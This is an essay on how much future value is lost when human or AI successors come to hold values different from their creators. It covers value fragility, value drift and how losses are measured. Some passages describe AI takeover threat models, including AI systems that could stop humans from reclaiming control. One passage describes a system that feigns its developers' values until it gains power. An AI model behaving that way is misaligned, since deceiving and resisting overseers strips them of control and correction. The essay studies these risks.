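# How much future value is lost when successors differ in values from their creators

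## What counts as a loss of future value

Every generation leaves the world to others who want somewhat different things from it. Philosophers and researchers who study the long-term future ask how much of what the earlier people cared about is lost when those who later run the world hold different values from the people who made or raised them. AI has made this question more pressing because AI systems could come to make most of the world's important decisions, and nobody knows whether their values would end up further from those of people alive today than the values of distant human descendants would.

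A *successor* is any agent that takes over control of the future from its *creator*, the person, generation or system that made, raised or trained it. Children are the most familiar example, and they get their values partly from genes and partly from parents, schools and friends. A later culture inherits from an earlier one through books, laws and habits, even where no living person links the two. Genetically altered people might grow up in an unchanged culture with temperaments that their parents chose. An emulated mind is software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to think as that person does. It would start with all of that person's values, though someone could then edit them. AI systems pick up patterns from the human text they are trained on, and developers train them further toward desired conduct. Once AI systems design other AI systems, the creator is itself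 a successor, and humans are only indirect creators of the new systems.

*Value transmission* is the process by which a successor comes to hold values like its creator's. *Value drift* is change in the values held along a line of successors, whether or not anyone would endorse the change. The forum post *Is value drift net-positive, net-negative, or neither?* cites a broad definition of drift that covers any change in values and a narrow one that covers only a fading motivation to act altruistically. Drift in the narrow sense is bad almost by definition, but the broad sense also includes changes such as the spread of opposition to slavery, so it leaves open whether drift is good or bad. The glossary of IPBES, the intergovernmental platform on biodiversity, uses the term *value change*, which includes a reordering of priorities even if no value is abandoned.

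A *handover* is the deliberate or gradual transfer of important decisions to successors. An *AI takeover* happens when AI systems gain control against the intentions of the people who made them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in an interview with Filan (2021), calls a system aligned if it is trying to do what its creators want; an *unaligned AI* is one that is not trying to do this. In his default picture of failure, handover gradually becomes takeover. People delegate more and more work and understand less and less of what is going on, until they cannot take the work back because nothing else does it as efficiently and because the systems could stop them. If the values guiding the future then stop changing for a very long time, which is called *lock-in*, any difference between the successors' values and their creators' values at that point will persist. Much of the disagreement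 about how much value is lost concerns *value fragility*, the claim that strong optimization for slightly different values leads to futures worth almost nothing by the original values.

### Putting a number on a future

Saying that a future has lost 90% of its value requires a scale. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defines one by comparing futures with gambles. It assigns 1 to a best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and 0 to human extinction with no morally valuable successor. A future is worth 0.5 if a guarantee of it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. On a scale from 0 to 100, a future worth 10 is as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction.

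Low scores are harder to accept than they look. Anyone who gives a peaceful and happy world 10 out of 100 must prefer an 11% chance of the ideal future, with an 89% chance of extinction, to a certainty of that world. As Moorhouse and MacAskill grant, some moral views don't allow every pair of futures to be compared, and on those views no such percentage exists.

The two fixed points are conventions, like the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer, and only the size of one difference relative to another carries meaning. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, accordingly identifies the value of humanity's future with the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct at once and painlessly. Because that amount is a difference, one can speak of fractions of it without finding a natural zero. The *share of value kept* is then:

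share kept = (value of successor's future − value of extinction) ÷ (value of baseline future − value of extinction)

The *baseline* is the future we compare with the successor's, and the *standard* is the set of values we use to judge both. If extinction is set at zero, the fraction of value kept is the value of the successor's future divided by the value of the baseline future, and the loss is one minus that fraction. A figure for the loss has no definite meaning unless it comes with both a baseline and a standard.

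### The baseline

Suppose the best feasible future is worth 100, the expected future under human control is worth 40, and the successor's future is worth 10. In the right-hand column, the successor's future is instead worse than an empty universe.

| Baseline | Value of baseline | Loss if the successor's future is worth 10 | Loss if it is worth −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 100 | 90% | 120% |
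| Expected human-run future | 40 | 75% | 150% |
| Empty universe | 0 | none: a gain of 10 points | 20 points (no percentage exists) |

All the entries in the third column describe the same future. The table could also include the loss from replacing human control with this successor, which is 30 points, or 30% of the best feasible value. Writers who report losses of 90%, 75% and 30% may agree on what will happen and how good it will be.

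Definitions of existential catastrophe, the term for events about as bad as human extinction, differ in the baseline they use. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, observe that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which is based on destroying humanity's potential, compares the outcome with the most optimistic future within reach. Under that definition, failing to achieve something wonderful counts as a catastrophe even if nothing went wrong along the way. They propose measuring the loss against expected value instead.

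However, that baseline changes over time. In one of their cases, a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth, leaving a slight chance of escape, and later that chance disappears. They count two catastrophes because each event wipes out most of the expected value that remained. For example, expected value might fall from 40 to 4 and then to 0.4. Each step is a 90% loss, but the first removes 36 points and the second 3.6, so percentage losses measured at different times can't be added together.

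The right baseline depends on the decision. The best feasible future is the baseline for measuring how much room there is for improvement, but someone deciding whether to let AI systems take over needs to compare that outcome with what would happen otherwise. The research organisation Forethought argues in an essay on handing decisions to AI systems that the handover only has to beat the alternative. It adds that human values will change a great deal over long periods anyway. The expected human-run future would therefore also be run by successors with different values, and it would be a mistake to evaluate it as if people would hold present values forever.

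The less value one expects from a human-run future, the more the loss measured against the ideal exceeds the loss measured against what humans would have done. Forethought's essay series *Better Futures* considers the possibility that a future in which humanity survives would be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. If the human-run future in the table were worth 10, the successor's future, also worth 10, would be a 90% loss against the ideal and no loss against what humans would have done.

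A future worse than an empty universe, such as one full of suffering, can make the loss exceed 100%, at which point it is no longer a share of the original value. Ratios mislead even more when the baseline itself is bad. If the human-run future is worth −5 and the successor's is worth 10, dividing the second by the first gives −200%, even though the change is plainly an improvement. A difference in points remains meaningful in both cases.

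How far the value of a future can fall below zero depends on moral views as well as facts. In an illustration by Moorhouse and MacAskill, the worst feasible future scores −1 on two utilitarian views and −10,000 on a third, which caps how good outcomes can be but not how bad. On the third view, a 1-in-10,000 chance of the worst future cancels practically all the value of an otherwise certain best future.

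People disagree about whether successors would produce such futures. In the comments on *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future*, a forum post about where civilisation is heading, one commenter fears that an attempt at alignment could almost succeed, keeping people alive but denying them some important part of what they value. Another replies that failed attempts would usually leave no people alive.

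### The standard

A creator's *present values* are the ones it holds now, and its *reflective values* are the ones it would hold if it were fully informed and had thought carefully. Something is *impartially good* if it is good from no particular point of view, so that wellbeing counts equally whoever has it.

These three standards can disagree about the same future. A generation might eat farmed animals, love its festivals and want its descendants to keep both, but be succeeded by vast numbers of happy, conscious emulated minds who keep neither. By the generation's present values, nearly everything is lost. If its members had understood what the animals felt and reflected on it, they might have wanted the farms closed but still wanted human families and festivals to continue. By those reflective values, the loss is partial, because the farms are gone but so are the families and festivals.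 An impartial judge may find no loss at all, because this future has a great many good lives and no farms.

Greaves similarly concludes that if posthumans or AI systems displaced *Homo sapiens*, this need not be a catastrophe from the impartial point of view, provided they were intelligent and sentient too. She adds in a note that even an AI without any experiences might avoid catastrophe if it created large numbers of other beings who fared well. Under the impartial standard, the value of the future depends on what it contains, regardless of who is in charge.

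The boundary between reflective values and impartial good is less firm than the example suggests. As the Forethought essay points out, many philosophical views equate what is objectively valuable with what people would want if they were ideally reflective. Present values are also hard to define. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) describe "human values" as a flexible expression and doubt that human preferences are obviously the right target for AI. People disagree, so anyone who uses present values as the standard has to specify whose values count. Which standard to use is a separate dispute.

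Lost value can't be measured by the successor's own satisfaction, because almost any successor would then count as having lost nothing. Christiano notes that a society that went down a bad path would by construction be happy with where it ended up, and that no one outside would be there to correct it. Moorhouse and MacAskill raise the possibility that future people will engineer their own preferences, and their children's, to be content with mediocre circumstances.

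People who agree to judge the future impartially can still reach very different estimates of how much value is lost. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people who stay within the solar system. They give it an illustrative value of 0.8 on views that cap how much value a future can have, and 0.0001 on a view where value grows without limit as a civilisation uses more resources.

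### Changed values and changed beliefs

A successor can act differently from its creator while wanting the same things. A doctor who bled a patient with an infection in 1800 wanted the patient to live, as does a doctor who prescribes antibiotics today. We can test whether values have changed by asking whether the creator and successor would still disagree if they had the same information.

One commenter in the thread under *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* thinks that most of what looks like bad values in humans would not survive this test, because it comes from mistakes in reasoning about the world and about moral philosophy. Another proposes a cleaner division, between changes in what someone believes and changes in the rule that leads from beliefs to values. This division is hard to apply because philosophers disagree about whether a claim like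 "Animals matter morally" is a belief that can be right or wrong, or a value.

Some preferences seem to change without new information. Most models of rational action let preferences change only when beliefs do, but *Preference Change*, by Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, constructs a formal model that drops this assumption. A change in taste may also leave the underlying value intact. In a debate in Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, one participant is content to stop enjoying broccoli and start enjoying some other food, but does not want to lose the value of having food she enjoys, so a descendant with strange tastes may have kept everything that mattered to her.

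The distinction matters for the accounts because learning and drift can favour opposite choices. *A model of value drift* gives them separate terms. Later decision-makers know more, which favours waiting, but they may want other things, and some patterns of drift can favour locking in a decision early. The reflective standard makes part of this correction automatically, since it is based on what the creator would want with full information. False beliefs can also destroy value even when values don't change. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe future people who treat digital minds as mere tools because biased AI advisers have led them to that convenient conclusion. Such people could care about suffering as much as their ancestors did.

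### The expected loss

Nobody knows which kind of successor will end up in control, so an overall figure has to average over the possibilities:

expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

Here pᵢ is the probability that successors of kind i take control, and Lᵢ is the share of value lost if they do. The probabilities sum to one, including a term for extinction if extinction is possible. Every loss must be measured against the same baseline and by the same standard.

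In an invented example where the best feasible future is worth 100, there is a 60% chance of human descendants whose future is worth 40, a 25% chance of AI systems that share their creators' values and whose future is worth 50, and a 15% chance of unaligned AI whose future is worth 10. The expected loss relative to the best feasible future is 0.60 × 60% + 0.25 × 50% + 0.15 × 90% = 62%, and more than half of it comes from the human descendants. Relative to the expected human-run future of 40, the human descendants contribute no loss, the aligned systems count as a 25% gain, and unaligned AI counts as a 75% loss. The expected loss is then 0.15 × 75% − 0.25 × 25% = 5%, and unaligned AI is its only source.

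The size of an estimate also depends on whether it covers the whole sum or a single Lᵢ. Christiano guessed in 2021 that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, which already includes the chance that things go well. He put the loss close to 100% if alignment fails as badly as it can.

*Better Futures* breaks the same quantity down differently, multiplying the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century (Surviving) by the expected value of the future if that loss is avoided (Flourishing). An AI takeover lowers Surviving if the AI's future is worth almost nothing, and Flourishing if it is worth a modest but real amount. Entering the same takeover under both counts the loss twice.

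## The view that small differences in values cost nearly everything

The best-known argument for value fragility comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. His January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* argues that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals in detail, and the standards people use to revise those morals.

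Yudkowsky expects a good future to be strange, with beings who look nothing like us pursuing pleasures we could not understand. He expects a dull future if our successors fail to inherit human values. His main example is a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, the dislike of doing the same thing repeatedly. Such a mind might find the single best experience and replay it forever, everywhere it could reach. Each moment might be excellent, but Yudkowsky thinks a universe containing only that moment would be worth almost nothing.

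Leaving out other values could do similar damage. A mind might value the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend without caring whether the discovery or the friend existed. Or it might value discoveries but not conscious experience, and fill the universe with unconscious machines making discoveries that nobody enjoyed. Yudkowsky claims that several human values, though not all, are essential in this way. Defenders of the view often compare it to dialling a phone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right does not connect you to someone 90% similar to the person you wanted.

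Yudkowsky argues that even an intelligent mind without boredom would not see endless repetition as a mistake, because it would judge its goals by the values it already had. He also doubts that such a mind would develop boredom just because boredom is useful. Any mind has to try new things to find good options, but humans want novelty well after further searching is unlikely to be worthwhile. A mind that only maximizes will stop searching at that point and keep repeating the best option it has found.

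All of these examples remove a value completely. Yudkowsky has also made a stronger claim, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). Yudkowsky expects that if someone took an exact description of worthwhile happiness and made small changes to it, the value of the resulting future would fall rapidly with each change. If he is right, a successor must have every essential human value and have each one almost exactly right.

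Carlsmith describes an agent's values with a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a score. He defines value fragility as the claim that if two agents' reflective values differ slightly, a future that one of them optimizes very intensely will be worth little by the other's reflective values. The definition applies to any two agents, not only to humans and AI systems.

The definition also leaves open whether two agents with different opinions today would still differ after reflection. Two sisters who argue about politics might have the same reflective values. If so, fragility could be true in general, but neither sister would lose value if the other's reflective values shaped the future.

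### Why similar goals come apart at extremes

According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people start to optimize for it. Carlsmith bases the case for fragility on a version called *extremal Goodhart*, which concerns the effects of very powerful optimization.

Suppose the creators want people to live well, and their successor wants people to report that they are living well. In everyday circumstances, the two goals lead to almost the same actions. Curing diseases and building good houses improve people's lives, and people then report that their lives are better. Someone who watched the successor for decades might never notice that its goal differed from its creators'.

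The goals agree because the options are limited. A successor with more power and better technology would have many more options, and some would raise the reports without improving any lives. It could alter people's brains so that they always gave the highest rating, or build trillions of tiny devices that did nothing except give that rating. The devices would probably need far less matter and energy per report than a good human life does, so a successor that searched thoroughly for the highest total would choose something like them.

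By then, a very high score on the successor's goal is no evidence of a high score on the creators' goal. We should therefore expect the successor's favourite future to be about as good, by the creators' standard, as a random arrangement of matter. Most people would find a random arrangement worthless, so they should expect the successor's favourite future to be worthless too.

Human moralities may diverge similarly. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares them to train lines that share a track before branching off to different cities. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that people should give to charity and should not steal from the poor. In Alexander's caricature of each view at its extreme, the utilitarians fill the universe with drugged rats and the believers sing hymns forever inside giant jewelled cubes.

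Carlsmith does not consider the argument airtight. It still needs an explanation of when and why the correlation between the two goals breaks down, and if the correlation only weakens, some of the value will remain. Whether a random arrangement of matter is worthless also depends on the values used to judge it. People who care mainly about preventing suffering may be fairly content with such an arrangement, because it contains hardly any suffering.

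The smaller the difference in values, the more the argument depends on extreme optimization. The stock example of an unaligned AI is a system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. That goal is so far from human values that even a modest effort toward it produces almost nothing people care about. But an AI system with slightly mistaken ideas of honesty and helpfulness might act much like a system with the correct ideas, unless it had enormous power and pursued its own ideas single-mindedly.

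### What happens to values that a goal leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about one way the loss can occur. In its model, a human cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot maximizes a *proxy*, an objective that includes some of these attributes and omits at least one, and nobody changes the proxy along the way. The attributes draw on shared resources, so once the robot has used up any slack, it can increase one attribute only by reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum below which it cannot fall.

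If the world settles into a final state under these assumptions, every omitted attribute must be at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could reduce it a little, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final. The robot reduces the omitted attributes only because they use resources and add nothing to its score.

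Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. The starting values and the path below are invented, and no attribute can fall below zero.

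| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the designers benefit, because revenue and engagement were so low that increasing them was worth the sacrifice. Then total utility falls while the proxy score keeps rising, and the designers end up worse off than when they started. Choosing a different pair of attributes would not have helped, since every pair leads to a final utility of 14.1 from this starting point.

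Still, 14.1 is 71% of the best possible total, so most of the value remains. The losses are larger if the omitted attributes can fall much further. Suppose there are only two attributes, a and b, their sum cannot exceed zero, and total utility is −2⁻ᵃ − 2⁻ᵇ. Each extra unit of an attribute then adds half as much utility as the previous one, and each further unit lost subtracts twice as much as the previous one. When both attributes are zero, total utility is −2. A robot that cares only about a can raise it to 3 by pushing b down to −3, which lowers utility to about −8. If it raises a to 10, utility falls to about −1,024.

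The main theorem generalizes this example. It requires that, for any level of utility, the feasible states at least that good form a bounded set, so that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or below that level. This condition is necessary and sufficient to guarantee disaster for every incomplete proxy. When it holds, completely optimizing the proxy will eventually take utility below any given level, however low, if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough, whatever method the robot uses. The condition holds, for example, when each attribute contributes separately to utility and to resource use, each extra unit uses at least some fixed amount of resources, and the benefit per unit of resources shrinks toward zero as the attribute grows.

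The theorem supports Yudkowsky's claim that leaving out one value can be ruinous, but it does not show how low the floors are in practice. The variety of experiences cannot fall below a single experience repeated forever, whereas suffering could increase enormously. A floor at zero can also be ruinous if values multiply instead of adding up. If the four attributes in the table were multiplied together, the final state would be worth nothing. Yudkowsky's examples seem to depend on something like multiplication, since he thinks no amount of discovery can compensate for the absence of consciousness. Someone who values endless bliss even if it is repetitive will reject that assumption in the case of boredom.

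Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid this result. If the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, a suitably chosen proxy can improve only when true utility improves. This is hard in practice because nobody has a complete list of the attributes to protect. Alternatively, the human can replace the proxy at regular intervals with one built from whichever attributes currently matter most. This produces steady improvement as long as the robot wastes no resources, moves slowly enough for the human to react and does not interfere with the updates. If the robot might waste resources, the best guaranteed outcome is a gain of zero, which the human gets by switching the robot off immediately.

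The theorem therefore applies most directly to a successor that no one can correct. If a generation of humans omits something important, the next generation can correct it, unless the omission has been locked in.

### When an approximation is close enough

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that Yudkowsky's examples involve an unrealistic kind of error. His essay shows that value does not survive if someone sets one of its components to zero, but this is little evidence about smaller changes. Faces could be called fragile in the same sense, she argues, because a picture without a nose does not look like a normal human face. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but an AI system that has learned from many photographs almost never does. Leaving boredom out of a written list of human values is like the child's mistake, and she suspects that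 people formed their view of fragility before modern machine learning made other kinds of error more relevant.

The recommendation example illustrates her point. Suppose the proxy includes all four attributes but gives revenue 20% too much weight and well-being 20% too little. The robot then reaches a total utility of 19.8 out of a possible 20, a loss of about 1%, compared with the 29% lost when two attributes were omitted.

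Grace also argues that human values occupy a region instead of a single point. People would probably still differ somewhat after reflection, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how they reflected. If an AI system's values fall inside that region, a future it runs should be no worse in expectation than one run by some other human. She can't think of a utility function that would be disastrous to optimize and yet is close enough to a human one for training to produce it.

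Defenders of fragility can reply that faces are the wrong test, because an image generator produces typical faces, while a powerful optimizer looks for the outcome that scores highest on its learned idea of what is good. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of an image classifier, with no other constraint, they tend to get noise and strange patterns rather than a perfect example of what that part detects. A learned idea of a good life might work well on ordinary lives and fail in the same way at the extreme. This seems to me the best reply to Grace, though it assumes that the successor stops learning about human values while its power continues to grow.

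Grace herself raises another reply, based on deception. A system that understands its situation might pretend to have the values its developers want until they give it power. Developers could then learn nothing about its goals from its good conduct during training, and those goals could be almost anything. In that case the difference in values is no longer small, so one can expect a large loss without believing that tiny differences are fatal.

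Fragility can usefully be treated as a measure of sensitivity. The question "Is value fragile?" then has no answer until someone specifies what changes in the values, by how much, and how those values shape the future. For example, removing some examples from an AI system's training data is a different change from deleting a term in the utility function of a perfect maximizer. Deleting the same term also matters less in a system that people can still correct.

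*Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research note, illustrates how much the type of change matters. Adding a minus sign to a correct description of human values barely changes the text, but a system that optimized the result would produce the worst possible future. If the description is instead a smooth, bowl-shaped function with a single optimum at the bottom, slightly changing its parameters moves the optimum only slightly, and little value is lost. The note estimates that a non-trivial fraction of the approximations AI systems might realistically end up with would lead to catastrophe, and another non-trivial fraction to good outcomes.

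Even with the type of change specified, its size is hard to define. An AI system might represent two ideas of fairness very differently when people consider them almost identical, or treat two ideas as nearly the same when people would find one of them appalling. Developers can measure how often a system's answers match human answers, but they have no accepted way to measure how far apart the underlying values are. This weakens Grace's confidence that the error will be small as much as it weakens any confidence that it will be fatal.

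### Other people's values

Extremal Goodhart does not depend on one of the agents being a machine. Carlsmith develops this into a challenge for anyone who fears unaligned AI because of fragility but is happy to leave the future to other humans. The challenge combines three premises:

1. Different people's values would remain at least slightly different after reflection.
2. If someone optimizes the future intensely for slightly different values, it will be worth almost nothing by mine.
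3. Whoever ends up in control of the future will optimize it intensely.

If all three are true, nearly everyone else is to me what the paperclip-maker is to humanity. Carlsmith points out that some of his friends endorse futures that Yudkowsky uses as examples of ruin, such as a universe of endlessly repeated bliss or pleasant experiences inside simulations. Even people who seem to agree may want very different things at the extreme. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, might prefer it empty. Classical utilitarians could also split into factions that define perfect pleasure slightly differently, and each would regard the others' ideal universe as a waste.

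Selfishness creates a more ordinary version of the problem. If Bob mainly wants good things for himself and Sally mainly wants good things for herself, they may agree on every principle and still place little value on each other's ideal futures.

The argument also applies within a single life. Reading a book or falling in love can change my values a little, so my future self would be a danger to the values I have now. Taken to its conclusion, the reasoning implies that the future can be good only if I take complete control of it now. Carlsmith calls this distrust of everyone except one's present self a deeper atheism. He does not hold the view or attribute it to Yudkowsky, and he expects many humans would create futures far better than paperclips. But he argues that several of Yudkowsky's premises lead toward this view unless something blocks the inference.

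If fragility holds between humans, most of the loss would occur even without an AI takeover. If the best feasible future is worth 100 by one person's reflective values, that person might value a future run by other people's descendants at 1 and a future run by unaligned AI at 0.1. The AI takeover would destroy 90% of the value of the human-run future, but that is only 0.9 points, while 99 points would be lost under human control anyway. Grace similarly observes that someone who expects another human's future to be vastly worse than their own has more general problems to worry about than AI.

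### Which premise to give up

A defender of fragility who wants to trust human heirs has to reject or weaken at least one of the three premises. The most obvious choice is to deny that people's values would remain different after reflection. Humans share bodies, genes and ways of learning, which may be enough to make their values converge. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Yudkowsky's own account of why AI values go wrong makes it harder to accept, because humans reflect under the same conditions. He argues that failed predictions correct a mind's false beliefs but nothing similar corrects its goals, so reflection could stop at many consistent sets of values.

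The reason people converge would also matter. If good reasoning leads everyone to the same values, a highly intelligent AI might reach them too, and there would be less reason to fear it. If people converge because of their shared biology, AI systems might not converge with them, but then someone has to show that people are biologically similar enough for their values to still agree under extreme optimization.

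Another option is to deny that whoever is in charge will intensely optimize the future. People with different values already live together without finding out what their neighbours would do with absolute power, because laws and rival powers prevent anyone from having it. Carlsmith suggests that, seen this way, alignment looks less like a problem about values and more like one about the balance of power. One commenter on his essay adds that if sharing the world with agents who have different values were bad in itself, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive. Yet few people think they would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion, even though each person would have a larger share of power in the smaller world.

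Giving up this premise weakens the defender's case, since AI systems held in check by others would also be less dangerous. But a balance of power offers limited reassurance, because a world divided among many AI systems that each want a different kind of office supply might still contain nothing that people value. Carlsmith concludes that those who care about good things need enough power to protect those things, though not complete control. The commenter also accepts that AI systems could be bad for humans if they were warlike or naturally formed a coalition against humans.

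I think the easiest premise to give up is that *any* slight difference in values would lose almost everything. Yudkowsky's essay and the theorem both concern values that are missing altogether, and neither shows that the same loss follows when a successor has all the right values in slightly wrong proportions. A defender could hold that human differences are usually tolerable differences in proportion, but that an AI system might lack something essential, such as any concern for conscious experience. Fragility would then still be a serious reason to fear some successors. But the defender could no longer argue that an AI system's future will be worthless simply because training is imperfect, and would need evidence about which values the training is likely to miss.

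## The view that AI successors drift much as human descendants do

Carlsmith aimed his challenge at people who fear AI systems but trust human heirs. The economist Robin Hanson thinks this trust is misplaced. He expects the values of human descendants to end up very different from ours even without advanced AI, so he sees little reason to treat AI systems as the only successors that could waste the future.

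### Drift without AI

Hanson made the argument in a 2018 blog post, *On Value Drift*. He says that what happens in any part of the future depends on what the agents there prefer, how much influence each has, and what constraints they face. A river valley might fill with dams because most of its inhabitants want electricity, because the few who want it own the land, or because the valley has no coal. Someone who loves the valley may welcome a change in constraints, such as a cleaner way to generate power. They have more reason to worry about changes in preferences or influence, which can leave the valley under the control of people who want something else.

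Preferences have always changed, and Hanson thinks the distance between past and present values has tended to grow. He compares this drift to a random walk and sees no obvious limit to it. So anyone whose concern for other agents falls quickly as those agents' values diverge from their own should expect a bad long-run future, with or without AI.

Suppose that human values move one step further from today's every century. Anna's concern for the future falls by a tenth with each step, so she values the future ten centuries from now at 35% of what it would be worth to her if its inhabitants shared her values. Ben's concern halves with each step, so he values the same future at about 0.1%, and almost all of its value is lost to him even though all the successors are human.

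AI might compress those ten steps into one century. Hanson discusses this in a passage that the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, posting as bgarfinkel, quotes and disputes. Hanson grants that faster change makes drift worse for people with intermediate discount rates, who give later years less weight but still care about them. People who care only about the next few years have little at stake, and people who weigh all centuries equally would face a very long period of values far from their own at either pace. Hanson adds that altruistic discount rates should follow the pace of change instead of the calendar, which would remove much of the remaining difference.

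In the same passage, Hanson says that machines able to outcompete humans for jobs would not make value drift much worse. Human culture already allows a very wide range of values. Genetic engineering will widen it, and emulated minds could widen it further by editing their own brains. AI systems could in principle have any values, but Hanson expects them to begin in social roles close to the ones people hold now.

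His post *How Plastic Are Values?* adds that culture can teach later generations to enjoy much of what people today would find unpleasant. He accepts that this probably has limits, and that many people could be unhappy if change came faster than culture could adapt. This adaptability is reassuring to those who judge the future by the wellbeing of whoever is alive then, but not to those who judge it by the creators' present values.

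Hanson also doubts that people change their values mainly by thinking harder. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he describes large modern changes in values about work, family, death and international relations, and says they typically come at the end of a fight between factions. The winners then explain why everyone should be happy with the result, and he asks how much we can trust them. If careful thought had produced these changes, earlier generations might have lost nothing by the standards they would have reached on reflection, but the case for that is much weaker if the changes came from winning fights.

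In *To Imagine AI, Imagine No AI*, Hanson proposes comparing an AI future with one in which people somehow prevent, forever, any AI that might take control. Human values would drift in that future too, so AI is responsible only for whatever loss it adds to that drift.

### AI systems as descendants

Hanson has a separate argument about how to feel toward AI successors. He claims that evolved things are reliably wary of coexisting rivals, even similar ones, and reliably indulge their descendants, even different ones. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* he argues that future AI systems are descendants, since they don't yet exist alongside us as rivals.

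Hanson means it literally when he calls AI systems our descendants, though some critics call this a crazy metaphor because AI systems have no DNA. In its general form, Darwinian selection applies to anything that tends to cause similar things in the future that share this tendency. A thing can do this by persisting, by making the things around it more like itself or, most importantly, by creating new things like itself. DNA is only one mechanism for this. Hanson thinks cultural evolution has driven most human change for hundreds of thousands of years, so anyone who picks up your habits is partly your descendant.

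This definition is broad. If you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, they are your descendants too, but they share few of your features and friction soon stops them. A computer virus that makes exact copies of itself will probably die out, while one that can alter its copies might start a longer lineage. A novel can inspire similar novels, but it depends on human readers and writers to reproduce.

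Hanson therefore argues that the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit more of our features, need our support most, do the least harm to our other descendants, and are likely to spread under many different conditions. He expects advanced AI systems to meet these criteria well, because they already inherit nearly everything they can from our culture.

Several readers objected in the comments on the post. One said that people love particular individuals and care about humanity because of traits that humans share, such as the capacity for human-like experience, but rarely care about descendants simply because they are descendants. Another said that instinct and tradition make many people care about biological descendants, and that calling AI systems descendants gives nobody a reason to extend that care to them.

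Hanson could reply that many people already care about heirs who share none of their DNA. A teacher may be prouder of a student who carries on her work than of a nephew who ignores it. But she is proud because of what the student learned from her, so the reply only helps if AI systems inherit what we value in ourselves, and defining them as our descendants doesn't show that they do.

Hanson's ranking is also compatible with the fear he is trying to remove. An AI system that killed or impoverished human children would harm his other descendants, so it would rank badly. Once AI systems exist, they will live alongside people and compete with them for resources, so they will be rivals as well as descendants. Human children also live alongside their parents, but they start out weak and usually take over slowly.

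### Why solving alignment once may not be enough

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett applies the same reasoning to the hope that solving alignment will secure the future. He argues that even if the first powerful AI systems try to do exactly what their creators want, people will still have children, cultures will still change, and AI systems will still build new AI systems, so solving alignment once does not fix the values of later generations. He notes that drift tends to look small over short periods but can seem enormous over long ones. He knows of no good solution, and he fears that a permanent global regime strict enough to stop cultural, biological and artificial evolution might be worse than the drift.

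Critics answer that aligned AI would change the situation. If AI systems held most of the world's power, humans could argue and change their minds freely, and the systems (or the people directing them) could step in whenever values moved outside some agreed range. No earlier generation had such a safeguard. Barnett could respond that someone has to choose the range, and that systems able to enforce it forever would be a form of lock-in. The systems would also influence what people come to want, through their advice and the society they make possible, so human values would not develop independently.

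Garfinkel questions whether humanity has ever controlled its future. Nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that large states, widespread slavery, more disease and stricter social hierarchies would follow. He argues that no generation really gets to choose the future as long as competition is strong or random drift is substantial. So it is unclear what people mean when they worry that AI will make humanity "lose control" of its future.

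Garfinkel suggests three clearer versions of the worry. Even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives, future people might be unusually dissatisfied with their world, or humanity might miss a rare chance to coordinate and lock in something good. He thinks all three could happen even if AI systems did roughly what their users intended. The missed chance might resemble the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control, which failed because of politics rather than how engineers designed the technology.

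The third worry gives AI a special importance that Hanson's argument does not account for. One reader of Garfinkel's post suggests that AI will take control of the future one way or another, which would make the transition to AI humanity's first and last chance to steer it. If so, the loss may need to be measured against a future that people could have secured, rather than against the drift that would have happened anyway. As Garfinkel points out, missing the chance is bad only if the people who took it would have chosen something better than the default.

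### The limits of human biology

Garfinkel disagrees with Hanson mainly because he thinks human biology creates very strong biases toward certain values, if not hard limits, and AI systems would not need to share them. Someone who fears that future agents will have extremely different and bad values therefore has good reason to focus on AI. Garfinkel thinks AI could lead to a future much worse by our current values than farming was by hunter-gatherers' values.

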